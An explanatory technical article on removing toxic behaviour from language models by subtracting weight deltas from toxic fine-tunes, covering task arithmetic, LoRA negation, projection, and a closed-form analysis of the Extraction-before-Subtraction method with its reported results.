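# Separating toxicity from shared language skills before subtracting a toxic fine-tune from a language model

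## What a toxic weight delta is, and the tools for splitting it

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adding it to the text. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text from the web, so the models also pick up the web's insults, threats and slurs. Researchers have tried to reduce such output, which they call toxic, by filtering the training text, training further on polite text, and steering the choice of words as the model writes. Other methods edit the model itself. An engineer trains a copy of the model on toxic text, works out how the training changed the numbers inside the copy, and subtracts that change from the original.

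The subtraction takes little compute and reduces toxicity. But a model fine-tuned on toxic comments has also been trained to write grammatical English about whatever the commenters were arguing over, and subtracting everything it learned may remove some of that ability too. Several research groups have therefore tried to split the weight change into two parts so that they can subtract only the toxic one.

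### Weights, deltas and LoRA modules

Most of the numbers inside a language model, its weights, sit in rectangular tables called matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns a list of k numbers, x, into a list of d numbers, Wx, and text passes through a long series of such steps on its way to a prediction. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of texts, which shifts the weights a little. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed treating that shift as an object in its own right. With θ_pre for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after, it is

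τ = θ_ft − θ_pre.

They named it a task vector. The shorter word is delta, written ΔW for a single matrix. Adding the delta back to the original model recreates the fine-tuned one. Subtracting it, multiplied by a strength λ, gives

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ,

which moves every weight in the direction opposite to its training. If toxic text pushed one weight from 0.50 up to 0.53, subtraction at λ = 1 sets it to 0.47.

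A full delta is as large as the model. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a smaller kind. The original W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices whose product is the change:

ΔW = BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers between them. The full matrix holds about 16.8 million. The price is that BA can push the output in at most r independent directions. The pair B and A is a LoRA module.

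Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, subtract such a module by reversing the sign of B alone. They note that reversing both matrices changes nothing, because (−B)(−A) = BA. When they tried it as a check, the toxic module was exactly as toxic as before. Combining two modules matrix by matrix, as (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ + A₂), also produces the cross terms B₁A₂ and −B₂A₁ in addition to the intended B₁A₁ − B₂A₂. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, work on the multiplied-out ΔW, where no cross terms arise.

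### Where the word "anti-expert" comes from

A model trained on the behaviour that someone wants to remove goes by the name of anti-expert. The term comes from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, who did not touch the weights of the model they were detoxifying. They ran three models side by side: the base model, an expert fine-tuned on non-toxic comments, and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic ones. At each step every model gives each possible next token a score, and the method combines the scores as

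softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

Here z is the base model's output scores, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's. The factor α sets how strongly the expert and anti-expert change the base model's scores, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. A token that the anti-expert scores higher than the expert does becomes less likely. Later papers kept the name but applied the subtraction to the weights instead of the output scores.

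The problem of shared skill already appears in the DExperts experiments. Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert on comments from the same source so that they would differ mainly in toxicity. With large versions of both, the chance that GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 52% to 13%. The perplexity of its output (roughly, how improbable the text is under another model; lower is better) rose from 25 to 32. When they replaced the expert with the base model, toxicity fell only to 19% and perplexity rose to 52. They attribute the loss of fluency to a less effective contrast. This is plausible because when both tuned models write like commenters, the commenter's style largely cancels in z⁺ − z⁻. Without the expert, tokens typical of that style are penalized along with insults.

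### What a model learns from a toxic comment

The comments in that experiment, and in most of the work on toxic deltas, come from Civil Comments. According to *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (2021), the collection comes from a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released 1.8 million of the comments with toxicity ratings. It defined toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", and 8% of the comments counted as toxic. Ilharco and colleagues trained their anti-expert only on comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues used the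 same cutoff, which left them with 32,464 comments.

During training, the model then predicts every token of every comment, and each token contributes to the error that the weight changes reduce. Nothing in this procedure singles out the offensive words. For a research competition in 2021, annotators did mark the exact characters that make a comment toxic. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reproduces one of their examples, "Stupid hatcheries have completely fucked everything", in which "Stupid" and "fucked" are marked. The other four words are ordinary English, with a plural noun, a verb that agrees with it, an adverb in its usual place and an object. The sentence also has the style of a web comment, a blunt verdict with no greeting or evidence. Even the marked words follow normal grammar, since "stupid" is an adjective in front of its noun and "fucked" is a correctly formed past participle.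 Training makes the participle and the obscenity more likely in the same step, so deleting a list of bad words from the training signal would not cleanly separate the grammar from the toxicity.

The delta also picks up the subjects that toxic comments discuss, and some subjects are more common in toxic comments than in ordinary ones. Borkan and colleagues report that 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were rated toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A training set of toxic comments therefore over-represents that subject, and its delta will probably contain more of the language used to discuss gay people than a delta from ordinary comments would.

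It is harder to say how much general skill the delta holds. Hu and colleagues argue that an anti-expert must have valuable abilities, because even fabricated or hostile text requires command of language and narrative. The anti-expert as a whole does have these abilities, but the original weights could supply nearly all of the grammar and leave the delta with little beyond tone and topic. Sample outputs don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues print a harmless remark about not having to choose between progressives and conservatives, which their toxic-tuned model wrote in perfect comment style, but the original GPT-2 produced a forum post from the same opening words. A more direct test is to subtract the delta and measure which abilities the model loses.

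### Projection and singular value decomposition

The methods for splitting a delta rest on two pieces of linear algebra. The first is projection. Any list of numbers is a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction, and a delta is a very long one. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the toxic delta is t = (7, 1) and that a reference delta, from fine-tuning on other text, is r = (6, 8). Their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, is 7×6 + 1×8 = 50. The projection of t onto r is the part of t that lies along r:

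(t·r / r·r) r = (50/100)(6, 8) = (3, 4).

The remainder is (7, 1) − (3, 4) = (4, −3). Its dot product with r is 24 − 24 = 0, so the two are orthogonal, or at right angles. A method of this kind treats (3, 4) as the shared component, which it leaves alone, and (4, −3) as the toxicity-specific component, which it multiplies by λ and subtracts. If there are several reference directions at right angles to each other, the sum of the projections onto them is the projection onto the subspace they span.

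The arithmetic can split t along any r, including a random one, so calling the remainder "toxicity" is a hypothesis that only experiments can support. The size of the remainder depends on the cosine similarity of t and r, which is their dot product divided by both lengths. Its square gives the share of t's squared length that lies along r. In the example the cosine is 0.71, so that share is half. At a cosine of 0.1 it would be 1%, and subtracting the remainder would hardly differ from subtracting the whole delta. Small cosines are common. Ilharco and colleagues found that deltas for different image-recognition tasks were typically close to orthogonal, with the largest exceptions among similar tasks such as reading digits.

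The second tool, singular value decomposition or SVD, needs no reference. It takes one matrix and writes it as a sum of simple pieces,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

each of which picks up one input direction v, stretches it by a singular value σ, and sends it out along one output direction u. The v's are mutually orthogonal, and so are the u's. Take the matrix M with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the vector (1, 1) into (4, 4) and the vector (1, −1) into (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2. (M is symmetric, which is why input and output directions coincide; usually they differ.) The first piece is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), the second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and together they make M again. Squaring and adding the entries gives 16 for the first piece out of 20 for M, so the first piece alone keeps 80% of the matrix by that measure.

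SVD splits the weight delta of a rank-16 LoRA module into at most 16 rank-one pieces, few enough to examine one at a time. It ranks them by size, but a piece's size doesn't reliably indicate what it encodes, so the largest piece of a toxic delta could encode the comment format rather than toxicity.

### Measuring toxicity and damage

Most studies of toxic deltas score text with Detoxify, a family of open-source classifiers that return a number between 0 and 1. A model's toxicity score is the average over its outputs, and its toxicity ratio is the share of outputs above a threshold, usually 0.8. In examples from Zhang and colleagues, telling someone they must be really stupid scored 0.943, while a flat statement that Justin Trudeau is not intelligent scored 0.023. The gap is consistent with a warning on the page for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, one of the three Detoxify models, that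 text containing swear words or insults is likely to score as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. That model was trained on Civil Comments, so a study that scores with it and also fine-tunes on Civil Comments uses the same dataset to define the toxic behaviour and to judge its removal.

DExperts used a different scorer, Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.5 and 25 attempts per prompt, so its percentages are not comparable to Detoxify ratios. They will also be hard to reproduce, because the API is due to shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 61 papers that had used it to evaluate language models.

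A low toxicity ratio is not useful if the model no longer writes English. Ilharco and colleagues trained a GPT-2 Large to predict toxic comments as badly as possible. None of its outputs crossed the toxicity threshold, but its perplexity exceeded ten billion. Detoxify gave its outputs an average toxicity score of 0.45 and those of an equally broken GPT-2 Medium 0.00. This suggests that Detoxify's scores mean little on garbled text.

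Perplexity is the most common check for damage. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each correct next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/16 would have a perplexity of 16, and the original GPT-2 Large scores 16.4 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The DExperts figures instead measure how a larger model rates the text that the steered model wrote. Ilharco and colleagues report the largest λ that keeps perplexity within 0.5 points of the original, and Zhang and colleagues follow the same rule for GPT-2. The increases in their tables are small because of this limit, so they are not evidence that the edit was harmless.

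A model can also predict Wikipedia text tolerably well and still repeat itself when it generates text. Hu and colleagues therefore measure 4-gram repetition, roughly the percentage of four-word sequences in an output that repeat an earlier one, and in their toxicity tests they discard any model that averages 20 or more. They also run control tasks unrelated to toxicity: next-token prediction, exam questions on factual knowledge, school mathematics, harder reasoning puzzles and instruction following.

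### The 200-instruction test

Zhang and colleagues built a toxic data set of instructions and responses because newer models answer requests, whereas GPT-2 only continues text. They took toxic comments from Civil Comments and had ChatGPT write an instruction that each comment could answer, which gave them 26,792 pairs for training an anti-expert. For testing, they had GPT-4 write instructions from a separate portion of the comments, then selected 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic ones. Hu and colleagues reuse both the training pairs and the test.

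The test counts an instruction as toxic if its Detoxify score is above 0.01, which is a low threshold. The toxic half includes a request to insult someone on the internet, but also a user asking whether it is pathetic to struggle with multiple accounts. Before any editing, Alpaca-LoRA, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA model, gave toxic answers to 20 of the 100 toxic instructions and to none of the other 100, so nearly all the room for improvement is in the toxic half. Across all 200 instructions, one answer changes the toxicity ratio by half a percentage point. When the ratio is near 10%, the standard error is about two points, so a gap of one or two points between methods may be due to chance.

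## Subtracting the whole toxic delta, and when it damages the model

Ilharco and colleagues tested plain subtraction, the simplest use of a toxic delta, on GPT-2 Large, which they fine-tuned on toxic comments for five passes through the data. Each version of the model generated 1,000 continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial", a prompt chosen to elicit more toxic text.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxicity ratio | Average toxicity score | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
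|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Toxic delta subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Random vector in place of the delta | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction cut toxic continuations from 48 in 1,000 to 8, a drop far too large to be chance. The rise in perplexity means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token fell by about 3%.

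The toxicity ratio fell less in smaller models, from 4.3% to 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% for GPT-2 Small. The evidence that subtraction worked on the Small model is weak, because a random vector gave 3.2% and samples of 1,000 are too small to distinguish 2.5% from 3.2%. Ilharco and colleagues also tried RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings, with 25 continuations for each. Toxicity fell again but remained considerable on the hardest 1,200 openings.

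In their image experiments, subtraction removed more accuracy on tasks where fine-tuning had added more. They suggest that when fine-tuning changes little, the delta has no clear direction to reverse. Subtraction would then be weakest on models that already show the unwanted behaviour strongly. GPT-2 Large was a favourable case because toxic training raised its rate of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%.

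### What the perplexity limit hides

Ilharco and colleagues raised λ in steps of 0.1 as far as their half-point perplexity limit allowed. A more damaging delta would have reached that limit at a lower λ, leaving more toxicity in the model. Damage from subtracting shared skills can therefore show up as higher remaining toxicity, because the limit stops the subtraction earlier.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment under the same rule and reported a final λ of 0.5, meaning that they subtracted half of the toxic delta. Perplexity was 16.94, exactly half a point above their starting value of 16.44, and 2.0% of outputs were still toxic. Every strength from 0.6 upward, including subtracting the whole delta, must have raised perplexity beyond the limit.

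The limit also covers only Wikipedia text. Since the delta came from comments, I expect subtracting it to mostly harm the model's handling of informal argument and of subjects that commenters fight about. WikiText-103 contains little of either, so a model could get worse at discussing immigration and still predict encyclopedia articles almost as well as before.

### The controls

Ilharco and colleagues used the random vector to test whether any change of the same size would have worked. They drew random numbers for each layer and scaled them to the length of the toxic delta in that layer. Neither toxicity nor perplexity changed, so the direction of the delta matters. But this control is weak, because in a model with hundreds of millions of weights, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to any particular direction that affects the model's behaviour. A stronger control,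 which their published comparison lacks, would be to subtract a delta trained on non-toxic comments. If that also lowered toxicity, part of the effect would come from moving away from comment style in general.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large directly on comments with toxicity scores below 0.2, and the resulting model did worse than subtraction on both toxicity and perplexity. But the comparison favours subtraction, because they adjusted the strength of the subtraction to stay within the perplexity limit and left the fine-tuned model at full strength.

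Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments as badly as possible, was also tested unevenly. In the image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues tried models partway between the original and the gradient-ascent version, and these balanced forgetting and preservation better than subtracting a delta did. The text experiment has no such intermediate models, so it shows that gradient ascent at full strength severely damages GPT-2, but not whether an intermediate model would do worse than subtraction.

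The badly damaged model also shows that the two toxicity measures can give opposite results on broken text. No output scored above 0.8, so the ratio alone would suggest that the edit was a complete success. But the average reached 0.45, which would suggest that the edit had made the model more toxic. For the average to be that high with no output above 0.8, at least two in five outputs must have scored above 0.2.

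### Reversing a LoRA module

Zhang and colleagues define the negation of a LoRA module as a module that subtracts BAx from the model's internal signal h, where the original added it. They reverse the sign of B alone to do this, but reversing the sign of A alone would work equally well.

The same definition works for modules with a different structure, such as (IA)³, which multiplies some of the model's signals by learned factors that start at 1. A factor l changes a signal h by (l − 1)h, so the negated factor must be 2 − l. If training raised a factor from 1 to 1.1, negation sets it to 0.9. Reversing the factor's sign would give −1.1 and reverse the whole signal, not just the change made by training. As a check, Zhang and colleagues tried reversing the sign at several strengths, and perplexity ranged from 844 to 3 billion.

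Their results for GPT-2 Large, which began at a toxicity ratio of 5.8% and a perplexity of 16.44, allow a comparison of adding and subtracting the same delta:

| Kind of delta | Toxicity ratio, added | Perplexity, added | λ for subtraction | Toxicity ratio, subtracted | Perplexity, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.2% | 16.46 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| LoRA | 34.3% | 17.00 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 16.67 |
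| (IA)³ | 20.5% | 17.33 | 0.6 | 0.9% | 16.92 |

Subtracting the whole LoRA module worked best, leaving one toxic output in 1,000 and keeping perplexity well within the limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small modules disturb unrelated abilities less because they change fewer weights. However, adding the LoRA module raised perplexity by 0.56 points, while adding the delta from full fine-tuning raised it by only 0.02, which complicates this explanation. The two kinds of training also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data.

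The same figures give a rough test of how much general skill a toxic delta holds. If it contains skills that help with ordinary text, subtracting it should hurt Wikipedia predictions more than adding it does. The full delta fits this pattern, since subtracting half of it worsened predictions by 0.50 points and adding all of it worsened them by 0.02. The LoRA module shows the reverse, with predictions worsening by 0.23 points after subtraction and 0.56 after addition. The differences are small and come from single reported runs, but they suggest that the amount of shared skill depends on the anti-expert's training method. Separating out that skill before subtraction may therefore preserve much more of the model's ability with some deltas than with others.

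For Alpaca-LoRA, Zhang and colleagues trained the instruction-following module further on toxic responses, then subtracted only the change from this extra training, at λ = 0.4. The number of toxic answers to the 100 toxic instructions fell from 20 to 6. GPT-4's average helpfulness rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 6.85 to 7.13 for the toxic instructions and fell from 7.87 to 7.63 for the 100 ordinary ones. The researchers also rated the answers themselves, preferring the edited model on 27 ordinary instructions and the original on 31, with 42 ties. This difference could reflect a small loss of helpfulness or none. The edited model declined when asked to insult someone, which surprised the researchers because their instruction data contained no similar refusals.

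### When subtraction provably works

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved that, under certain conditions, subtracting one task's delta removes that task and spares another. They studied a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2) with one layer and one attention head, the component that relates tokens to one another. Each task is a yes-or-no classification with its own pattern, a vector μ of length 1. An input contains copies of μ, copies of −μ and background tokens orthogonal to both. The answer is yes if copies of μ outnumber copies of −μ, and no otherwise.

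The correlation between two tasks is the dot product of their patterns,

α = μ₁·μ₂,

which runs from −1 to 1. Tasks are irrelevant to each other at α = 0, aligned when α is positive and contradictory when it is negative. The edited model combines two deltas:

θ = θ₀ + τ₁ − λτ₂.

Li and colleagues add λτ₂ and allow λ to be negative. If we flip the sign, λ is again the strength of the subtraction. The edit succeeds if the model can still do task 1 but fails at task 2.

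A calculation that leaves out the network's nonlinear parts shows why α matters. Suppose each delta only strengthens the model's response along its own pattern. After subtraction, the response to task 1's pattern is 1 − λα, and the response to task 2's pattern is α − λ. If α = 0, subtraction lowers only the second. If α = −0.8, subtracting τ₂ strengthens the response for task 1 to 1 + 0.8λ. But if α = 0.8, removing task 2 takes a λ of at least 0.8, which cuts the response for task 1 to 0.36 or less. If α = 0.2, a λ of 0.2 is enough, and the response for task 1 stays at 0.96.

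Theorem 2 of the paper establishes a version of this for the nonlinear network:

- For irrelevant tasks, any λ of 0 or more makes the model fail at task 2. The error on task 1 stays below a small constant plus a term proportional to λ, so very strong subtraction can still do harm.
- For contradictory tasks, λ must lie between a small positive value and an upper limit on the order of 1/α².
- For aligned tasks, success requires α to stay below 1 by some fixed margin c. Even then the proof covers only leaving τ₂ out or adding up to c/2 of it. It guarantees nothing for an actual subtraction.

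The aligned case makes more sense given that the starting weights θ₀ are also assumed to be random. The model can initially do neither task, so it can "forget" task 2 if τ₂ is never added. Detoxifying GPT-2 is harder because the original model already writes toxic text.

Li and colleagues checked the pattern on pictures of coloured digits, where the task was to tell odd from even. They varied how strongly colour correlated with the answer in each of two data sets and searched for the best subtraction strength. For irrelevant tasks, subtraction reduced accuracy on task 2, the one to be forgotten, to chance level (50%) and left task 1 at 95%. For contradictory tasks, accuracy was 5% on task 2 and 94% on task 1. For aligned tasks, the best strength was zero, so the model stayed 91% accurate on task 2.

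They also fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a delta trained only on the first Harry Potter book. Subtracting the full delta at full strength reduced the overlap between the model's output and the original text by 37% for that book, 35% for its sequel and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With a LoRA delta, the drops were 36%, 24% and 14%. The full delta therefore affected the sequel almost as much as the target book, and both deltas also reduced overlap with a novel by a different author.

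### What the theory implies for toxic text

Ordinary writing, the task to keep, and toxic writing, the task to remove, share spelling, grammar, word meanings and most of their topics. They therefore look strongly aligned overall, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that subtraction can separate them. Yet subtraction worked on GPT-2 with a modest increase in perplexity.

The starting weights probably explain much of the difference. In the theory, training starts from random weights, so each delta has to contain the entire skill. GPT-2 could already write English, so its toxic delta may hold little grammar. Damage depends on how much the weight changes overlap, which may be much less than the tasks themselves do. The theory also gives each task a single pattern, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and uses many patterns at once. Some patterns in a toxic delta may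 be aligned with ordinary writing, and others may be irrelevant or contradictory to it. The best theoretical case for splitting the delta is that a method could subtract only the irrelevant and contradictory patterns, which are the cases where the theory proves subtraction is safe. Li and colleagues did not test toxic text, and their theorem does not show how to identify those patterns.

The deltas for toxic and non-toxic comments may not be close to orthogonal. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that their image deltas can be added with little interference because most are nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were deltas for related tasks, and toxic and non-toxic comments from the same websites are surely related.

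Nor does a right angle guarantee safety. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, derived an upper limit on how much subtracting one delta can raise the loss (the error that training reduces) on another task:

increase in loss ≤ L·C·(3/2 + ε).

Here L measures how sharply the other task's loss can curve as the weights move, C limits the squared length of the deltas, and ε measures the largest overlap between them. Even if the deltas are orthogonal, so that ε is zero, the limit is still 1.5·L·C. The derivation assumes that each fine-tuned model has reached a flat point of its own loss. Actual damage can be far below the limit, but if a delta is long or the loss curves sharply, damage is possible whatever the angle between the deltas.

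### Side effects in robot-control models

The most thorough test of plain subtraction comes from robotics. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. For each of ten skills, such as opening a drawer, they subtracted that skill's delta from a model trained on all ten, then had the robot attempt every skill 20 times.

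At λ = 1, subtraction suppressed five of the ten skills while the others kept more than half of their original success rate on average. Three skills resisted removal, and subtracting either of the remaining two destroyed all ten. Wang and colleagues then chose a separate strength for each of the five removable skills and tested the edits from new starting positions. Every target skill failed in all 20 attempts, so all five edits would have looked successful if only the target skills had been tested. But the other skills kept just 52% of their original success rate on average, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another.

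The damage occurred even though the ten deltas were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.011. The average cosine also did not predict the damage, since it was almost identical across four sets of tasks while average success on the skills that were supposed to survive ranged from 6% to 62%.

Their results also suggest that perplexity may be an unreliable safety check. When Wang and colleagues added deltas to the model instead of subtracting one, one edit ruined the robot's behaviour but raised its prediction error less than a successful subtraction did. They had measured that error on correct recorded sequences, much as perplexity tests a language model on text that people wrote. But a robot acting on its own has to continue from its own mistakes, as does a model generating text. The analogy is limited because a slightly damaged paragraph may still be usable, while a robot either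 opens the drawer or does not.

Suppression was also easy to undo. After 250 steps of retraining, one removed skill was back at 85% success, while a model that had never learned it was still at zero. Wang and colleagues think this means subtraction had hidden the skill rather than erased it, though they tested only one skill and one training run.

They also tried projection to remove two skills at once. Before subtracting the deltas, they took out the parts that overlapped with each other or with a skill they wanted to keep. Subtracting at full strength still made the model collapse. At half strength, the protected skill survived, but the robot still succeeded in 15% to 40% of attempts at the skills it was meant to lose.

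## Extraction-before-Subtraction: comparing the toxic delta with an instruction-tuned one

Hu and colleagues compare a toxic delta with one from well-behaved training to decide which part of the toxic delta is general skill. Their method, Extraction-before-Subtraction (Ext-Sub), uses two LoRA modules trained on the same base model. The expert was trained on ordinary instructions with good answers, and the anti-expert was trained on the toxic instruction pairs that Zhang and colleagues built. Both had to learn to read an instruction and write a fluent reply, so Ext-Sub treats what the two modules have in common as general skill and the rest of the anti-expert as toxicity.

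The expert is also the module that Ext-Sub edits. LLaMA-7B, the base model in the main experiments, was not trained to follow instructions and needs the expert's delta to do so. The finished model is LLaMA plus the expert's delta minus the toxicity-specific component, so subtracting more than that component can undo the instruction training.

### The algorithm, row by row

Ext-Sub multiplies each module's thin matrices together to get the full ΔW, then works on one row at a time. Row i of ΔW controls how the module changes the i-th number in that layer's output. Let v⁺ be a row of the expert's ΔW and v⁻ the row in the same position in the anti-expert's.

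1. Divide each row by its own length, which gives v̂⁺ and v̂⁻, both of length 1.
2. Add them to get the "general" direction, g = v̂⁺ + v̂⁻.
3. Project v⁻ onto g. The result is the shared component.
4. Take the shared component away from v⁻. The remainder, e, is the toxicity-specific component.
5. Replace the expert's row with v⁺ − λe.

Step 1 prevents the longer row from dominating the sum, so g points exactly halfway between the two rows. The procedure depends on Hu and colleagues' hypothesis that a row's direction represents a capability and its length represents the strength of that capability.

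### What the five steps amount to

The steps reduce to a short formula, which Hu and colleagues do not give but which follows directly from their algorithm. Write c for the cosine similarity of the two rows. The dot product of v̂⁻ with g is 1 + c, and the dot product of g with itself is 2 + 2c, exactly twice as much. Projecting v̂⁻ onto g therefore always gives g/2, whatever the angle between the rows. Multiplying by the length of v⁻ gives the shared component, and subtracting that from v⁻ leaves

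e = |v⁻|(v̂⁻ − v̂⁺)/2.

(The one exception is a pair of rows pointing in exactly opposite directions, where g is zero and there is nothing to project onto.) Putting e into step 5 gives the new row:

v′ = (1 + λ|v⁻| / (2|v⁺|)) v⁺ − (λ/2) v⁻.

So Ext-Sub subtracts λ/2 times the toxic row and lengthens the expert row. In an example with v⁺ = (4, 0), v⁻ = (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 1, the toxic row has length 2, so v̂⁻ = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1.6, 0.8). The shared component is also (1.6, 0.8), which leaves e = (−0.4, 0.8).

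| Method | New row |
|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | (2.8, −1.6) |
| Subtracting only the part of v⁻ orthogonal to v⁺ | (4, −1.6) |
| Ext-Sub | (4.4, −0.8) |

The toxic row partly points the same way as the expert row, so plain subtraction weakens the expert along its own direction, from 4 to 2.8. Orthogonal removal leaves this component at 4, while Ext-Sub raises it to 4.4 but removes only half as much in the other direction. For any pair of rows, Ext-Sub gives the new row a component along v⁺ of |v⁺| + λ|v⁻|(1 − c)/2, which is never smaller than |v⁺|.

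Another way to write the result is v′ = v⁺ + (λ|v⁻|/2)(v̂⁺ − v̂⁻). This resembles the DExperts formula, with weights in place of output scores.

### How much of the toxic row counts as shared

Ext-Sub assigns (1 + c)/2 of the toxic row's squared length to general skill, where c is the cosine between the toxic and expert rows. Ordinary projection onto the expert row would assign c².

| Cosine between the two rows | Shared, by Ext-Sub | Shared, by projection onto v⁺ |
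|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At a cosine of zero, the toxic row has nothing in common with the expert row, but Ext-Sub still counts half of the toxic row as shared. Deltas from different kinds of training are often nearly orthogonal, so this may be the usual case. If so, the 50% comes from the formula and doesn't indicate which skills the two modules share.

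The extracted component overlaps substantially with the expert unless the two rows nearly coincide, and then e nearly vanishes. This contradicts Hu and colleagues, who justify the final subtraction by arguing that the overlap is very small. The cosine between e and v⁺ is −√((1 − c)/2), which is −0.71 for orthogonal rows, because Step 4 makes e orthogonal to the halfway direction g but not to the expert.

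The length of e is |v⁻|√((1 − c)/2), so an anti-expert that closely resembles the expert leaves little to subtract. This also explains why Hu and colleagues advise on the project's code page that Ext-Sub tends to work better with positive and negative examples that differ strongly.

The cosine may also depend on how the modules were initialized. LoRA starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers, so early in training each row of BA is a linear combination of A's random rows. If two modules start from different random numbers and train only lightly, their rows will be close to orthogonal even if both learned from the same text. Zhang and colleagues gave the modules they combined the same starting values in most experiments, and found that using different values usually reduced the benefit slightly. Hu and colleagues do not report whether their experts and anti-experts started from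 the same values.

Ext-Sub is also unstable when an expert row is very short. Suppose the expert barely changed a row, so that v⁺ is (0.04, 0) instead of (4, 0). Ext-Sub at λ = 1 then gives (0.44, −0.8). If v⁺ were (−0.04, 0), the result would be (−1.64, −0.8). A difference of 0.08 in the input becomes 2.08 in the output because step 1 discards the row's length. Plain subtraction would leave the difference at 0.08. How often such rows occur in real modules is unknown.

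### The missing control

The formula can amplify the expert as well as subtract toxicity, so either could explain an improvement from Ext-Sub. If the two rows have equal length and λ = 2, the new row is 2v⁺ − v⁻, which doubles the expert's contribution. One of the experts was trained on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. GPT-4 is usually polite, so doubling this expert's contribution might reduce toxic answers even without an anti-expert.

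A suitable control would multiply every expert row by the same factor as Ext-Sub does but subtract nothing. Hu and colleagues report no such test. Anyone could run it using their trained modules, which are available on the Ext-Sub page of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and include expert and toxic modules for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA.

The test would help show whether the method's rationale holds, as well as how much credit the method deserves. If the amplified expert did as well as Ext-Sub, a toxic data set would be unnecessary. If it did much worse, the case for subtracting the toxic delta would be stronger.

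### The storage worry

Hu and colleagues list storage among their open problems. Ext-Sub works on the full ΔW, and they note that the result may have a high rank, so that two thin matrices could no longer reproduce it accurately. The closed form removes this worry for LoRA modules. Multiplying each row by its own factor is the same as multiplying the matrix from the left by a diagonal matrix D, so the result is

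ΔW′ = D B⁺A⁺ − (λ/2) B⁻A⁻.

Multiplying by D cannot raise the rank, so the rank of the result is at most the sum of the two modules' ranks, which is 32 for the rank-16 modules in these experiments. The new B is D B⁺ and −(λ/2)B⁻ side by side, and the new A is A⁺ stacked on top of A⁻. Their product is exactly ΔW′, with no cross terms. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the new B and A together contain 262,144 numbers, twice as many as one rank-16 module and under 2% of the full matrix.

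### Toxicity on LLaMA-7B

Hu and colleagues trained a second expert on WizardLM, another set of instructions. They used the same toxic anti-expert with both experts and scored both on the 200-instruction test. In the table of their results below, the column for the toxic delta comes from the closed form, where plain subtraction removes λ times the delta and Ext-Sub removes λ/2 times the delta.

| Model | λ | Amount of toxic delta subtracted | Toxicity score | Toxicity ratio | Toxic answers out of 200 |
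|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic anti-expert | – | – | 0.586 | 49.0% | 98 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 expert | – | 0 | 0.164 | 12.5% | 25 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.135 | 10.0% | 20 |
| Ext-Sub | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 9.0% | 18 |
| Ext-Sub | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.108 | 6.0% | 12 |
| WizardLM expert | – | 0 | 0.207 | 14.5% | 29 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.201 | 16.0% | 32 |
| Ext-Sub | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.195 | 13.5% | 27 |
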